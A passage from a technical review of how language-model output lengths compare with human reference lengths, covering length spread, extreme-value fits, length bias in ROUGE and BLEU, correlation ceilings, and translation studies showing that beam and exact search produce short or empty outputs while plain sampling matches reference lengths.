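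| Texts in a lexical diversity study, tokens (*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*) | 273 ± 33 (0.12) | 466 ± 89 (0.19) |
| Rewritten news articles, words (Cekini and colleagues) | 511 ± 115 (0.23) | 496 ± 109 (0.22) |

DeepSeek's reviews show bunching most clearly, because their mean length is almost the same as the human mean but their standard deviation is a third as large. A quarter of the human reviews had fewer than 818 characters and another quarter had more than 1,810. GPT-5's ICLR reviews are harder to classify because their standard deviation, measured in words, is slightly larger than that of the human reviews but very small relative to their own length.

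The human spread includes differences between people, whereas all the texts from one model have, in effect, the same writer. A fairer comparison would pool several models. Combining the ICLR reviews by GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 in equal numbers raises the relative spread to 0.27, which is still only about half the human figure. Having a single writer therefore explains some of the models' narrower spread, but probably not all of it.

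The exceptions suggest that the task also affects how much lengths vary. In the lexical diversity study, the shortest human text had 247 tokens and the average was only 273, so most people may have stopped soon after reaching a required minimum. The news rewrites vary in length as much as the originals because each had to cover the same content as its original.

In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the opening of Wikipedia and news articles, or the title of a forum question, and had them write the rest. The models' sentences varied less in length than the human ones, and fewer were very long. The paper gives only averages for whole passages, and these don't track average sentence length, so the sentence results aren't evidence that passage lengths also varied less. Llama 2's Wikipedia articles had slightly shorter sentences than the originals (23.2 words against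 24.9) but were 1.9 times as long. On the forum questions, Llama 3.3 wrote longer sentences than people did, but its passages were less than a third as long.

### Fitting the longest answers

Averages and standard deviations describe the few very long answers poorly. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, fitted whole distributions to the word counts of 14,301 answers by GPT-4o. The questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. Jiao and colleagues varied the temperature and put the phrase "As previously stated," before some of the questions. Of the four families of curves they tried, the generalized extreme value distribution fitted best. It has a location µ, a scale σ and a shape c, and in SciPy, the software library they used, the chance that an answer has at most x words is

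F(x) = exp(−(1 − cz)^(1/c)), where z = (x − µ)/σ

For questions without the added phrase at temperature 0.7, the fit gave µ = 26.19, σ = 14.20 and c = −0.411. Jiao and colleagues call this a "Weibull-type" result and conclude that output lengths are bounded. This conclusion is wrong because of the sign convention. The expression 1 − cz reaches zero at z = 1/c when c is positive, which sets a maximum length, but it keeps growing with z when c is negative, so there is no maximum. SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution* page gives a range from 1/c to infinity for negative c, and the library's reference page for the function includes a warning that other sources and software use the opposite sign.

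Their own figures confirm the error. They report "maximum lengths" of 58 to 61 words, the values that the opposite convention gives for the fitted parameters. For the fit above, that is 26.19 + 14.20/0.411 = 60.7 words. But the longest answers in the four conditions had between 580 and 759 words. About 5% of answers had more than 108.7 words, and under SciPy's convention the same parameters give a 5.0% chance of exceeding that length.

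The length distribution has a heavy tail, in which doubling an already large length makes it only about 5.4 times less likely that an answer exceeds it. A separate curve that Jiao and colleagues fitted to the longest 5% of answers also has a heavy tail, with a shape parameter of 0.362, where positive values mean no upper limit. They also call that tail heavy, which is hard to reconcile with a bounded distribution. How heavy the tail is remains uncertain, since fitting the curve to only the longest 3% lowers the shape parameter to 0.183. An output cap still limits real answers, so "no upper limit" describes the fitted curve over the range of the data.

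The shape parameters for the other models were also negative, at −0.40 for Qwen3-8B, −0.37 for Qwen3-14B and −0.14 for DeepSeek-V3. The two Qwen samples had only 200 answers each, which leaves about ten in the top 5%. This family is best seen as a flexible curve that happens to fit. There is little theoretical reason to expect it here, because extreme value theory derives it for the maximum of many observations, not for individual ones.

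Comparing mean lengths can be misleading because a long tail can pull the mean above the median. The fitted GPT-4o distribution has a median of about 32 words and a mean of about 44. The study includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether their lengths have a similar tail.

### Distorted scores

Length differences also affect scores that compare a generated text with a reference. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, counts the words or short word sequences that the two texts share. Recall divides this overlap by the length of the reference, precision divides it by the length of the generated text, and the F1 score combines the two. Adding words can raise recall but never lower it. Suppose a generated text contains every word of the reference and is r times as long. For single words, the scores are

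recall = 1, precision = 1/r, F1 = 2/(1 + r)

At a length ratio of 1.25, the best possible F1 is 0.89. For the student reflections described earlier, the ratio is 5.3 and the best possible F1 is 0.32, even if the extra text is accurate and useful. Recall and F1 can therefore rank a long and a short answer in opposite orders.

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, is based on precision, which would reward very short outputs. It therefore multiplies the score by a brevity penalty when the output is shorter than the reference:

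penalty = exp(1 − reference length / output length)

An output containing only the first half of the reference has perfect precision, but BLEU's brevity penalty reduces its score to 0.37. An output containing the whole reference plus an equal amount of unrelated text scores about 0.5, because half of its word sequences don't match. BLEU normally calculates the penalty from total lengths across a test set, so long outputs can offset short ones. In the worked example, the outputs total 1,000 words and the human-written references total 800, so there is no penalty even though one output is 140 words shorter than its reference.

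In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested a range of summarisation metrics. Even after accounting for other factors, they found that most gave longer summaries higher scores. A statistical correction for length brought most of the metrics closer to human judgments of coherence.

The problem persists in newer metrics that compare ideas instead of words. Fichtl and colleagues measured how many of the weaknesses named by human reviewers also appeared in a generated review. For ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of these weaknesses, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those named by the other reviewers. But GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in the human reviews. They then limited each review to the number of weaknesses an average human reviewer had raised for that paper, averaging over all possible selections. On this measure, GPT-5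 was roughly level with the human reviewers.

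## Correlation between generated and reference length

Length tracking is the degree to which generated lengths rise and fall with reference lengths from prompt to prompt. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation coefficient over pairs of one output and one reference for the same prompt. Outputs and references can have the same overall distribution of lengths even if the model writes briefly on prompts where people write at length.

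### Pearson, Spearman and concordance

Pearson's correlation compares how far each length lies from its own average. If x is the reference length, y the generated length and a bar marks an average, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 when all the pairs lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. The worked example in the previous section had references of 40, 80, 120, 200 and 360 words and outputs of 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 words, in the same order. The numerator is 7,600 and the denominator is √(64,000 × 1,000) = 8,000, so r is 0.95. r is high even though the outputs rise by only 40 words while the references rise by 320, because the formula removes differences in average and spread.

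Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of lengths. It is exactly 1 here because ranking the outputs by length gives the same order as ranking their references by length.

The table keeps the references fixed and changes the outputs. In the last row, every output is 100 words longer than its reference.

| Generated lengths | Pearson | Spearman | Concordance | Ratio of means |
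|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 190, 200, 210, 220 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| 210, 190, 220, 180, 200 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 1.25 |
| 140, 180, 220, 300, 460 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.63 |

The first two rows contain the same five lengths, so the averages, the spreads and any distance between the two distributions are identical. Only the pairing differs, but Pearson's correlation falls from 0.95 to −0.25. The model in the last row has the largest excess and a perfect correlation. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients therefore measure how consistently generated length rises and falls with reference length, and don't measure excess length.

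The concordance coefficient combines tracking with agreement in level and spread:

concordance = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Concordance reaches 1 only if every output is exactly as long as its reference. The value of 0.21 in the first row is low mainly because output lengths vary so little, with a variance of 200 against 12,800 for the references. Low concordance can also come from outputs that track reference length poorly or have a different average length, so interpreting it requires the other measures.

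Shuffling the pairs gives a baseline for chance. The five outputs have 120 possible orders, and only one yields a correlation as high as 0.95. Krishnappa and colleagues used a similar baseline for content metrics, matching each Reddit question with a model's answer to a different question. Re-pairing leaves the distribution of output lengths unchanged, so it would also suit a length correlation.

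### The ceiling on the correlation

Even a model that tracks human lengths perfectly will usually have a correlation below 1, because both lengths in a pair are partly due to chance. Let m be the average length that people would write for a prompt, and e the amount by which one particular reference departs from it. Let g be the model's average length for that prompt, and d the departure of one particular output:

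x = m + e and y = g + d

Once the prompt is fixed, the person and the model write independently. The chance parts e and d therefore add nothing to the covariance of x and y, but they do add to the variances:

cov(x, y) = cov(m, g)
var(x) = var(m) + var(e)
var(y) = var(g) + var(d)

The reliability of a set of lengths is the variance between prompts divided by the total variance. For references it is var(m)/var(x), and for outputs var(g)/var(y). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

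observed correlation = corr(m, g) × √(reliability of references × reliability of outputs)

If generated and reference lengths both have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be only 0.5 even when their averages are perfectly correlated. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.6 between the averages.

Reliability is also the expected correlation between the lengths of two people's answers to the same prompts, which makes it a better standard for a model than a correlation of 1. If a model reproduced the distribution of human lengths for every prompt, its outputs under plain sampling would be like the answers of one more person. Their lengths would then correlate with the references as strongly as people's lengths correlate with each other, so if the correlation between people is 0.3, the model's would also be 0.3.

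A less human-like model could score higher. If its output always had exactly the average human length for the prompt, its lengths would have no chance variation, and the correlation would be the square root of the references' reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation would be 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the flawless model.

Researchers can raise the ceiling on the correlation by averaging the lengths of several texts per prompt. If one text has reliability R, the average of k texts has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Averaging ten outputs per prompt raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.91. But with a single reference per prompt, the ceiling rises only from 0.5 to 0.67, because the chance variation in the references remains. Estimating that variation requires several human answers to each prompt, as in the Reddit data of Krishnappa and colleagues.

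*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which shrinks when repeated runs are averaged, from the effects of temperature and choice of model, which remain. Averaging the lengths of ten answers generated at one temperature therefore improves the estimate of average length only for that temperature.

### How much repeated answers vary

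*On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much output length varies when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer 300 prompts 200 times each, using prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They chose 200 repetitions because estimating a prompt's standard deviation to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 193.

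The standard deviation of answer length for a single prompt averaged 162.3 tokens, with a median of 133.9, and exceeded 300 for one prompt in ten. The median ratio of standard deviation to average answer length was 0.145, so answers that average 1,000 tokens typically vary by about 145 tokens either way.

Longer answers varied more. The fitted line was

standard deviation = 0.1486 × mean length + 27.36

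which gives about 102 tokens for a prompt with a mean of 500 and about 325 for one with a mean of 2,000. The slope differed considerably across the six models that Shi and colleagues tested, from 0.107 to 0.204. Two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had slopes of 0.107 and 0.203. Training may account for this, but each model ran with its own default sampling settings, which may also have differed.

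The results also rule out a constant probability of stopping at each token. This model's answers to a given prompt tend to end at similar lengths, whereas a constant probability would make the standard deviation about equal to the mean, roughly seven times the observed spread. For one prompt with a mean length of 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping within the next hundred or so tokens rose from near 0 to near 1 over about 350 tokens.

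The main experiment used a temperature of 0.6 with top-k and top-p truncation, and lengths could well vary more under plain sampling. The figures also cover only the variation within prompts. Calculating the reliability would require the variance of the average lengths between prompts, which Shi and colleagues do not give.

*CASTILLO* (Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman, 2025) covered more models with fewer repetitions, collecting ten answers per prompt from 13 open models on seven sets of prompts. The standard deviation of answer length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the prompts, and was often high for programming tasks. No model consistently gave the longest answers, so models differ in which prompts they answer at length as well as in how much they write overall.

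Data from Merzouk and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the reliability of output length for one model and one task. They drew ten answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Answer lengths differed from the median for the same problem by 30.0 to 34.8 tokens on average, depending on whether the median included the answer being compared, and from the median for the whole set by 58.7 tokens. If both kinds of variation have a similar shape, squaring the ratios of these absolute differences gives the share of variance within prompts. This share is 26% to 35%, which implies a reliability of about 0.65 to 0.74. Even with perfectly reliable references, the correlation for single outputs could not go much above 0.81 to 0.86. With references of reliability 0.5, the limit would be about 0.6.

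Reliability can be far lower when the prompts do not call for different amounts of text. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) counted the ideas in each answer, which is related to length but not the same. Repeated sampling explained 33.70% of the variance and prompts only 4.22%. The choice of model explained 51.25%, but this would not affect a correlation computed for a single model.

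### Narrow ranges, outliers and pooled tasks

The correlation depends on the set of prompts as well as on the model. Suppose repeated outputs vary with a standard deviation of 162 tokens, the average reported by Shi and colleagues. If the prompts' average lengths have a standard deviation of 600 tokens, the reliability is 0.93. If the prompts all call for answers of similar length, and their averages have a standard deviation of only 100 tokens, the reliability is 0.28. The highest correlation the model can reach is then much lower, although its behaviour on each prompt is unchanged.

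Correlation can be misleading in studies that cover a single genre, because reference lengths may vary little. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), human-written scientific abstracts averaged 189 tokens (standard deviation 52), and abstracts rewritten by a model averaged 143 (standard deviation 21). Journals and conferences set similar length limits, which leaves little variation for outputs to match. In such data, the correlation could be near zero even if every output were within a few dozen tokens of its reference.

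One extreme text can turn a strong positive Pearson correlation negative. If the first output in the worked example were 15,000 words long instead of 180, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to −0.53. Spearman's would fall less, from 1 to 0, but that is still a large drop because the example has only five pairs. Models do produce such outputs. Perez-Ramirez and colleagues capped answers at 15,000 tokens and identified 956 combinations of model and prompt in which at least one of the ten answers had degenerated, often into repetition.

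An outlier can also create a correlation. Adding a sixth prompt with a 3,000-word reference and a 2,000-word output to the shuffled outputs raises Pearson's correlation from −0.25 to 0.99 and Spearman's from −0.30 to 0.26. Reporting both coefficients, with and without the longest texts, makes this easy to notice.

Pooling different tasks has a similar effect on a larger scale. Suppose three factual questions have references of 10, 20 and 30 words and outputs of 50, 80 and 50, while three essay prompts have references of 400, 500 and 600 words and outputs of 600, 700 and 600. The correlation is zero within each task but 0.96 across all six prompts, only because the model writes more for essays than for questions. Whether this counts as tracking reference length depends on the purpose, but the pooled correlation doesn't show how well output length follows reference length from one essay to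 another. Calculating the correlation separately for each task avoids the ambiguity.

### Published correlations

Few studies directly measure the correlation between generated and reference length. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, where they ran 12 models on 1,024 prompts from each of five question-answering datasets. They plotted generated length against reference length for one model, Phi-3-small. Most points lay above the diagonal, meaning that most outputs were longer than their references. They gave no correlation coefficient with the plot.

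Their averages do permit a cruder calculation, with one pair of numbers per dataset. The average reference had between 4.0 and 68.3 tokens.

| Dataset | Reference | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Phi-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 68.3 | 78.2 | 123.3 | 477.5 |
| GooAQ (Google questions) | 27.4 | 63.1 | 142.3 | 418.5 |
| MS MARCO (Bing questions) | 22.8 | 40.3 | 127.8 | 1,333.2 |
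| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 7.1 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 1,462.6 |
| TweetQA (questions on tweets) | 4.0 | 12.7 | 22.8 | 1,108.2 |

Across the five datasets, the correlation between average generated length and average reference length is 0.92 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.66 for GPT-4o mini and −0.70 for Phi-3-small. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more than the references on every dataset, but its average length rose and fell closely with theirs. Phi-3-small wrote most where the references were shortest, probably because it often failed to stop. Poddar and colleagues found a lot of irrelevant text in its answers, and their cap was about 2,000 tokens. Five averages are too few for a precise estimate, and they don't show whether a model writes more for questions with longer references within a dataset.

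Several other published correlations sound similar but measure different things. One is between an answer's length and its reward, which belongs with the evidence on preference training. Another is between the length of a question and the length of its answer. Jiao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, or −0.04 when the phrase "As previously stated," came before the question. The correlation between answer length and the length of the accompanying context was −0.02. They conclude that output length is largely independent of the input, which is more than these correlations support. A short question can need a long answer, so a prompt's length may be a poor guide to what it requires.

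In the mathematics data from Merzouk and colleagues, guessing the same length for every problem gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. Predicting from the prompt's length alone reduced the error to 52.4, and predicting from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt reduced it to 42.3. The model's output length therefore depended on the problem, mostly through information that the prompt's length does not capture.

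The relation also varies by task. *HoWToBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, reports a significant positive correlation between input and output length. Each additional input token was associated with 1.4 more output tokens in guided tasks and 6.1 more in open ones. Neither this result nor the one for GPT-4o includes human answers, so neither measures length tracking.

*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) reports a much higher correlation, about 0.84, between the lengths of arguments before and after models rewrote them. But the models were given the original text, whereas a model isn't given the reference and has to infer a suitable length from the prompt. The arguments also came from collections whose texts differ greatly in length, including student essays and a set of very short texts, and pooling them raises the correlation. The models lengthened the very short texts by about 40%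 on average and shortened the others. Average length fell from about 2,116 to 1,779 characters, a ratio that also happens to be 0.84.

In *Generating Knowledge Graph Paths from Textual Definitions using Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Prokhorov, Pilehvar and Collier (2019) trained small neural networks to turn a dictionary definition into a path through a hierarchy of concepts. The path for the bird called a swift runs from animal through chordate, vertebrate and bird to a narrower group of birds. The generated paths tended towards lengths that were common in the training data, and were too short or too long when the correct length was rare.

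If chatbots behaved the same way, their output lengths would cluster around typical values and correlate weakly with reference lengths. But paths averaging about five to eight steps are very different from prose, and the 2019 network predates current chatbots. The experiment also does not isolate training as the cause, because the network used a form of greedy decoding, choosing the most probable step each time.

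### Why a weak correlation does not identify the cause

The ceiling formula has three terms, and different combinations produce the same result. Each of these hypothetical cases gives an observed correlation of 0.25:

| Case | Correlation of averages | Reliability of references | Reliability of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People differ widely and the model reproduces their range | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
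| The model's repeated answers vary greatly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The model's average lengths follow the human ones poorly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, nothing is wrong with the model. Repeated outputs and several references per prompt would distinguish the three cases, but would not separate the effects of training from those of decoding. Both the model's average length for a prompt and the variation around it result from applying a decoding rule to the probabilities the model learned.

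Output length can fail to track reference length either because the model has not learned when people write briefly or because the decoding rule discards what it has learned. For example, a model might give the stop token a probability of 0.4 at the end of each sentence on prompts with short references and 0.1 on prompts with long ones. Under plain sampling, its answers average 2.5 and 10 sentences respectively, so they track the references. But if some other token always has a probability of 0.5, greedy decoding never stops, and every output runs to the length cap. A second model might give the stop token a probability of 0.2 on all prompts, so that even under plain sampling its answers average five sentences whatever the length of the reference.

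## What likelihood training and search predict, with the evidence from translation

If likelihood training fits a model perfectly to its data, plain sampling from the model reproduces the lengths in those data. Plain samples can therefore show whether a length mismatch comes from the decoding rule or from the probabilities the model has learned. Researchers worked this out mainly on machine translation between 2018 and 2022, when the usual complaint was that translations were too short.

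### What likelihood training minimises

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of text y in the data and q(y) the probability the model gives it. The average training loss is

average loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the texts are and doesn't depend on the model. D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model's:

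D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which is zero if the model gives every text its true probability and positive otherwise. At zero, plain samples have the same distribution as the data, including the same distribution of lengths. This holds for each prompt separately, so sampled lengths would also track the lengths of human answers from prompt to prompt.

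No real model reaches zero divergence from its training distribution. If D is the KL divergence for a whole text, Pinsker's inequality limits the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between sampled and training lengths to at most √(D/2). When D is 0.02, the distance is at most 0.1. But divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token text has a divergence of 5, which gives a limit of 1.58. That limit is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1, so researchers have to measure the lengths of long texts.

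The loss also barely changes when a small amount of probability is misplaced. Suppose nobody answers a prompt with an empty text, but the model gives the empty text a probability of 1 in 10,000. This leaves slightly less probability for real answers, which raises the loss by only about 0.0001 per text. Plain sampling would rarely produce the empty text, but a search for the most probable text might well find it.

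### The plain-sampling diagnostic

Eikema and Aziz state the central step of the diagnostic, which is that a model fits poorly if plain samples from it don't reproduce the statistics of the data. Comparing these samples with the decoded texts and the references gives three basic cases.

| Plain samples match training texts | Decoded texts match training texts | Training texts match references | Source of the mismatch |
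|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Decoding |
| No | Either | Yes | Imperfect fit or later training |
| Yes | Yes | No | Training data that differ from the references |

If a model's samples differ in length from the human references, sampling from the model before any later training shows whether the mismatch was already present after likelihood training. Those samples should be compared with held-out texts from the same source as the training data.

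Several causes can operate at once. If the training texts are 1.5 times as long as the references and the decoding rule shortens outputs by a fifth, the final length ratio is 1.2. Causes can also cancel each other out, so a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the model and the decoding rule are both sound.

### An example with three different lengths

Suppose a model gives the stop token a probability of 0.01 at every position, the word "the" 0.05, and every other token less than 0.01. As in the earlier example with this stopping probability, plain sampling averages 100 tokens and greedy decoding never stops, here because it always chooses "the". Only one sample in a hundred is empty.

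Exact search returns the empty text, which has a probability of 0.01. The most probable one-word text, "the", has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and each further word makes the best text at least 20 times less probable. Longer texts are common among the samples only because so many different longer texts are possible.

A beam of two is enough to make the output empty instead of endless. After the first step, the search keeps "the" (probability 0.05) and the empty text (0.01). After the second, the best unfinished text is "the the", with a probability of 0.0025. This is lower than 0.01, so the search returns the empty text.

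In this example, greedy decoding and search would fail in opposite directions even if the model matched the data's distribution exactly, so the failures don't require a fault in training.

### Why wider beams gave shorter translations

In translation systems of the late 2010s, a wider beam found more probable texts but made translations worse. Murray and Chiang (2018) argued in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* that the translations got worse because they got shorter. The table shows length ratios for their four systems, with the width of the widest beam in brackets.

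| Translation | Beam of 10 | Beam of 50 | Widest beam | Widest beam with word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.31 (1,000) | 1.02 |
| German to English | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.89 (75) | 1.00 |
| French to English | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.64 (200) | 1.03 |
| English to French | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.92 (200) | 1.05 |

With a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of the Russian-English translations were empty. The word reward in the last column adds a constant to a translation's log-probability for every word. Murray and Chiang tuned this constant by raising it when outputs were shorter than the references and lowering it when they were longer. The reward also restored most of the lost quality. The Russian-English BLEU score fell from 24.9 to 3.7 as the beam widened from 10 to 1,000, and the reward raised it to 25.7.

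Their explanation is that a model that works token by token has to allocate its probability in advance. For a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1. A full translation could score higher only if its total log-probability stayed above −10.1, and the correct one had already fallen below that by the third step. A narrow beam search still returned a proper translation because the empty one ranked 622nd at the first step, so the search discarded it immediately.

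Murray and Chiang trace the problem to label bias. The probabilities of all continuations of a partial text must sum to one, so if the model overestimates the partial text's probability, later tokens cannot correct the error. Nothing follows a stop token, so a text that stops too early keeps its overestimated probability. Eikema and Aziz object that label bias arises when a model receives its input only gradually, whereas a translation model has the whole source sentence from the start.

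*Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) illustrates the same effect with a partial omission. The English sentence is "Her husband is a former Tory councillor." After the German word for "councillor", greedy decoding adds a mention of the Tory party because the next word is more probable than a full stop. But the probability of continuing is divided among several phrasings, so the version that ends there and omits the party has a higher total probability than the greedy output, and a wide beam finds it.

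### The most probable translation is often empty

Beam search is approximate, so these results did not show what an exact search would return. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

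| Decoding | Length ratio | BLEU | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.02 | 29.3 | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 1.00 | 30.3 | 0% |
| Exact search | 0.06 | 2.1 | 51.8% |

Beam search with a beam size of 10 failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and the good lengths of its translations depended on those failures. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. Banning very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were only slightly longer than that.

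They concluded that the model itself was seriously flawed. This doesn't follow from the empty outputs alone because, as the worked example shows, even a perfect model can have an empty text as its single most probable output.

### Plain samples had about the right length

To test the model's probabilities directly, Eikema and Aziz trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. They compared references with plain samples and beam-search outputs on 6,000 held-out sentence pairs per language pair, estimating the average length of each group with a statistical model that gives each sentence its own expected length. The estimates for samples overlapped a fair amount with those for references, while the estimates for beam search differed from them in almost all cases and were usually shorter.

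They also drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On the held-out data, the empty translation appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences, depending on the language pair. When it did appear, it appeared only 1.2 times on average, so even at the upper end, about one sample in 3,000 was empty. By the diagnostic, most of the shortness in these systems came from decoding.

Plain sampling is still not a good way to translate. On German news translated into English, single samples scored 26.6 on METEOR, an automatic quality metric, compared with 39.4 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore suggest drawing a set of samples and choosing the one that agrees best with the others. An empty text would almost never be chosen because it has so little in common with the rest.

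The same pattern appears outside translation. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) compared a million texts from each language model it tested with a million held-out Wikipedia texts. For plain samples from four neural models, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances between length distributions were 0.014 to 0.037. With a randomised form of beam search, the distances rose to between 0.477 and 0.516. All these models compute probabilities token by token, so that design doesn't by itself make sampled texts too short.

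### Why the empty text has any probability

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how a tiny amount of bad data can determine the most probable text. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs. The bad outputs have to make up more than a third of the data before one of them becomes the most probable. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, the bad outputs need to make up only about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. Exact search would then always return a bad output, even though sampling would practically never produce one.

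Removing empty texts from the training data may not remove the problem. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that few people would bet $1,000 against $1 that a test set contains no empty outputs. A model can likewise give the empty text a small probability if it has seen stray stop tokens elsewhere in its training data.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed all empty training examples and still found that models preferred empty outputs. One cause they identified is that texts of every length end with the same stop token, so what the model learns about stopping at common lengths carries over to length zero. When they gave each output length its own stop token, the share of empty German-English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5% with a beam of 512. Uncertainty about length also mattered. In a separate English-German test,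 they kept only examples with the most common output lengths for each source length, enough to cover half of the data, and empty translations fell from 42.5% to 1%.

Label smoothing is another cause of short output. This change to the training loss, common in translation, takes about 10% of the target probability away from the correct token and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that it multiplies a text's probability by about 0.9 for every token, so a 20-token translation keeps 12% of its original probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a perfectly optimised model would give any translation of more than 121 tokens a lower probability than the empty one, whatever the source sentence.

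The measured effect is smaller. For German-English, Shi and colleagues found 43.0% empty outputs without label smoothing and 52.5% with it, so smoothing worsened an existing problem. The average log-probability per token of a reference was −0.40 without smoothing and −0.51 with it, while the log-probability of the empty text was −8.94 and −9.41. Dividing the empty text's log-probability by the per-token average gives the length at which the empty text becomes more probable than a typical reference. That length is about 22 tokens without smoothing and 18 with it. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that smoothing usually made the empty text outscore the beam-search result more often.

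### Constrained and open-ended tasks

A translation has to convey the meaning of its source sentence, while a story has few constraints on its content. To test how this difference affects length, Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, trained German-English and Chinese-English systems on transcribed talks and varied how much of each source sentence the model received. The task was ordinary translation when the model received the whole sentence, but with only the first tenth, it had to invent most of the output. Because the model design and the English texts stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate translation and story-writing systems.

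Given full source sentences, beam search produced outputs slightly shorter than the references. As the task became more open-ended, wider beams gave much shorter outputs, and greedy decoding gave outputs well above the reference length. Plain sampling, with 1,000 samples per sentence, produced outputs close to the reference length at every setting. Because all these methods used the same model probabilities, the differences in length between them came from the decoding rule.

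Repetition also increased. Given only the first tenth of a source sentence about a child born in New Delhi, the system wrote "A child" eight times in a row, even with a beam of four.

Riley and Chiang note that a model which ignores context fails in the same ways, as in the worked example. They suggest that their systems may not have been sensitive enough to context when the source gave little guidance. Those systems were trained on about 200,000 pairs per language, a very small amount by present standards, and a better model might be less affected.

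Their results on label smoothing differ from those above. Label smoothing had essentially no effect on length under beam search, but it moved plain samples from just below the reference length to just above it. A likely reason is that smoothing also lowers the probability of stopping where a sentence should end. Its effect on length therefore depends on the decoding rule, and perhaps on the amount of data or sentence length.

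### Imperfect stopping and accumulating errors

A model can produce samples of the right average length and still stop in the wrong places. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, checked whether the probabilities of six translation models matched actual frequencies. The probabilities for the stop token were much less accurate than those for other frequent tokens. When one English-German model predicted a stop with 90% to 95% confidence, it was right only 60% of the time. The older designs overestimated the stopping probability, while the transformer, which used label smoothing, underestimated it.

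These errors occurred even though the preceding text was always human-written, so the model's own earlier mistakes can't explain them. They are direct evidence that the model fits the data imperfectly. Early and late stops can still balance out in an average.

When generating text, a model continues from its own earlier output. A small error can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data, where its predictions are less accurate. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found signs of this in a small recurrent network and in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The entropy of each generated word, a measure of the model's uncertainty, drifted as the text grew longer, whereas it would stay constant in a perfectly calibrated model.

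Larger models have not solved this problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters before any instruction tuning. On Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy rose steadily over samples of up to 1,024 tokens, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The gap between the two shrank very slowly with model size, with an exponent of about −0.05, so a model 100 times as large would have a gap only about 20% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size would make the gap about 75% smaller.

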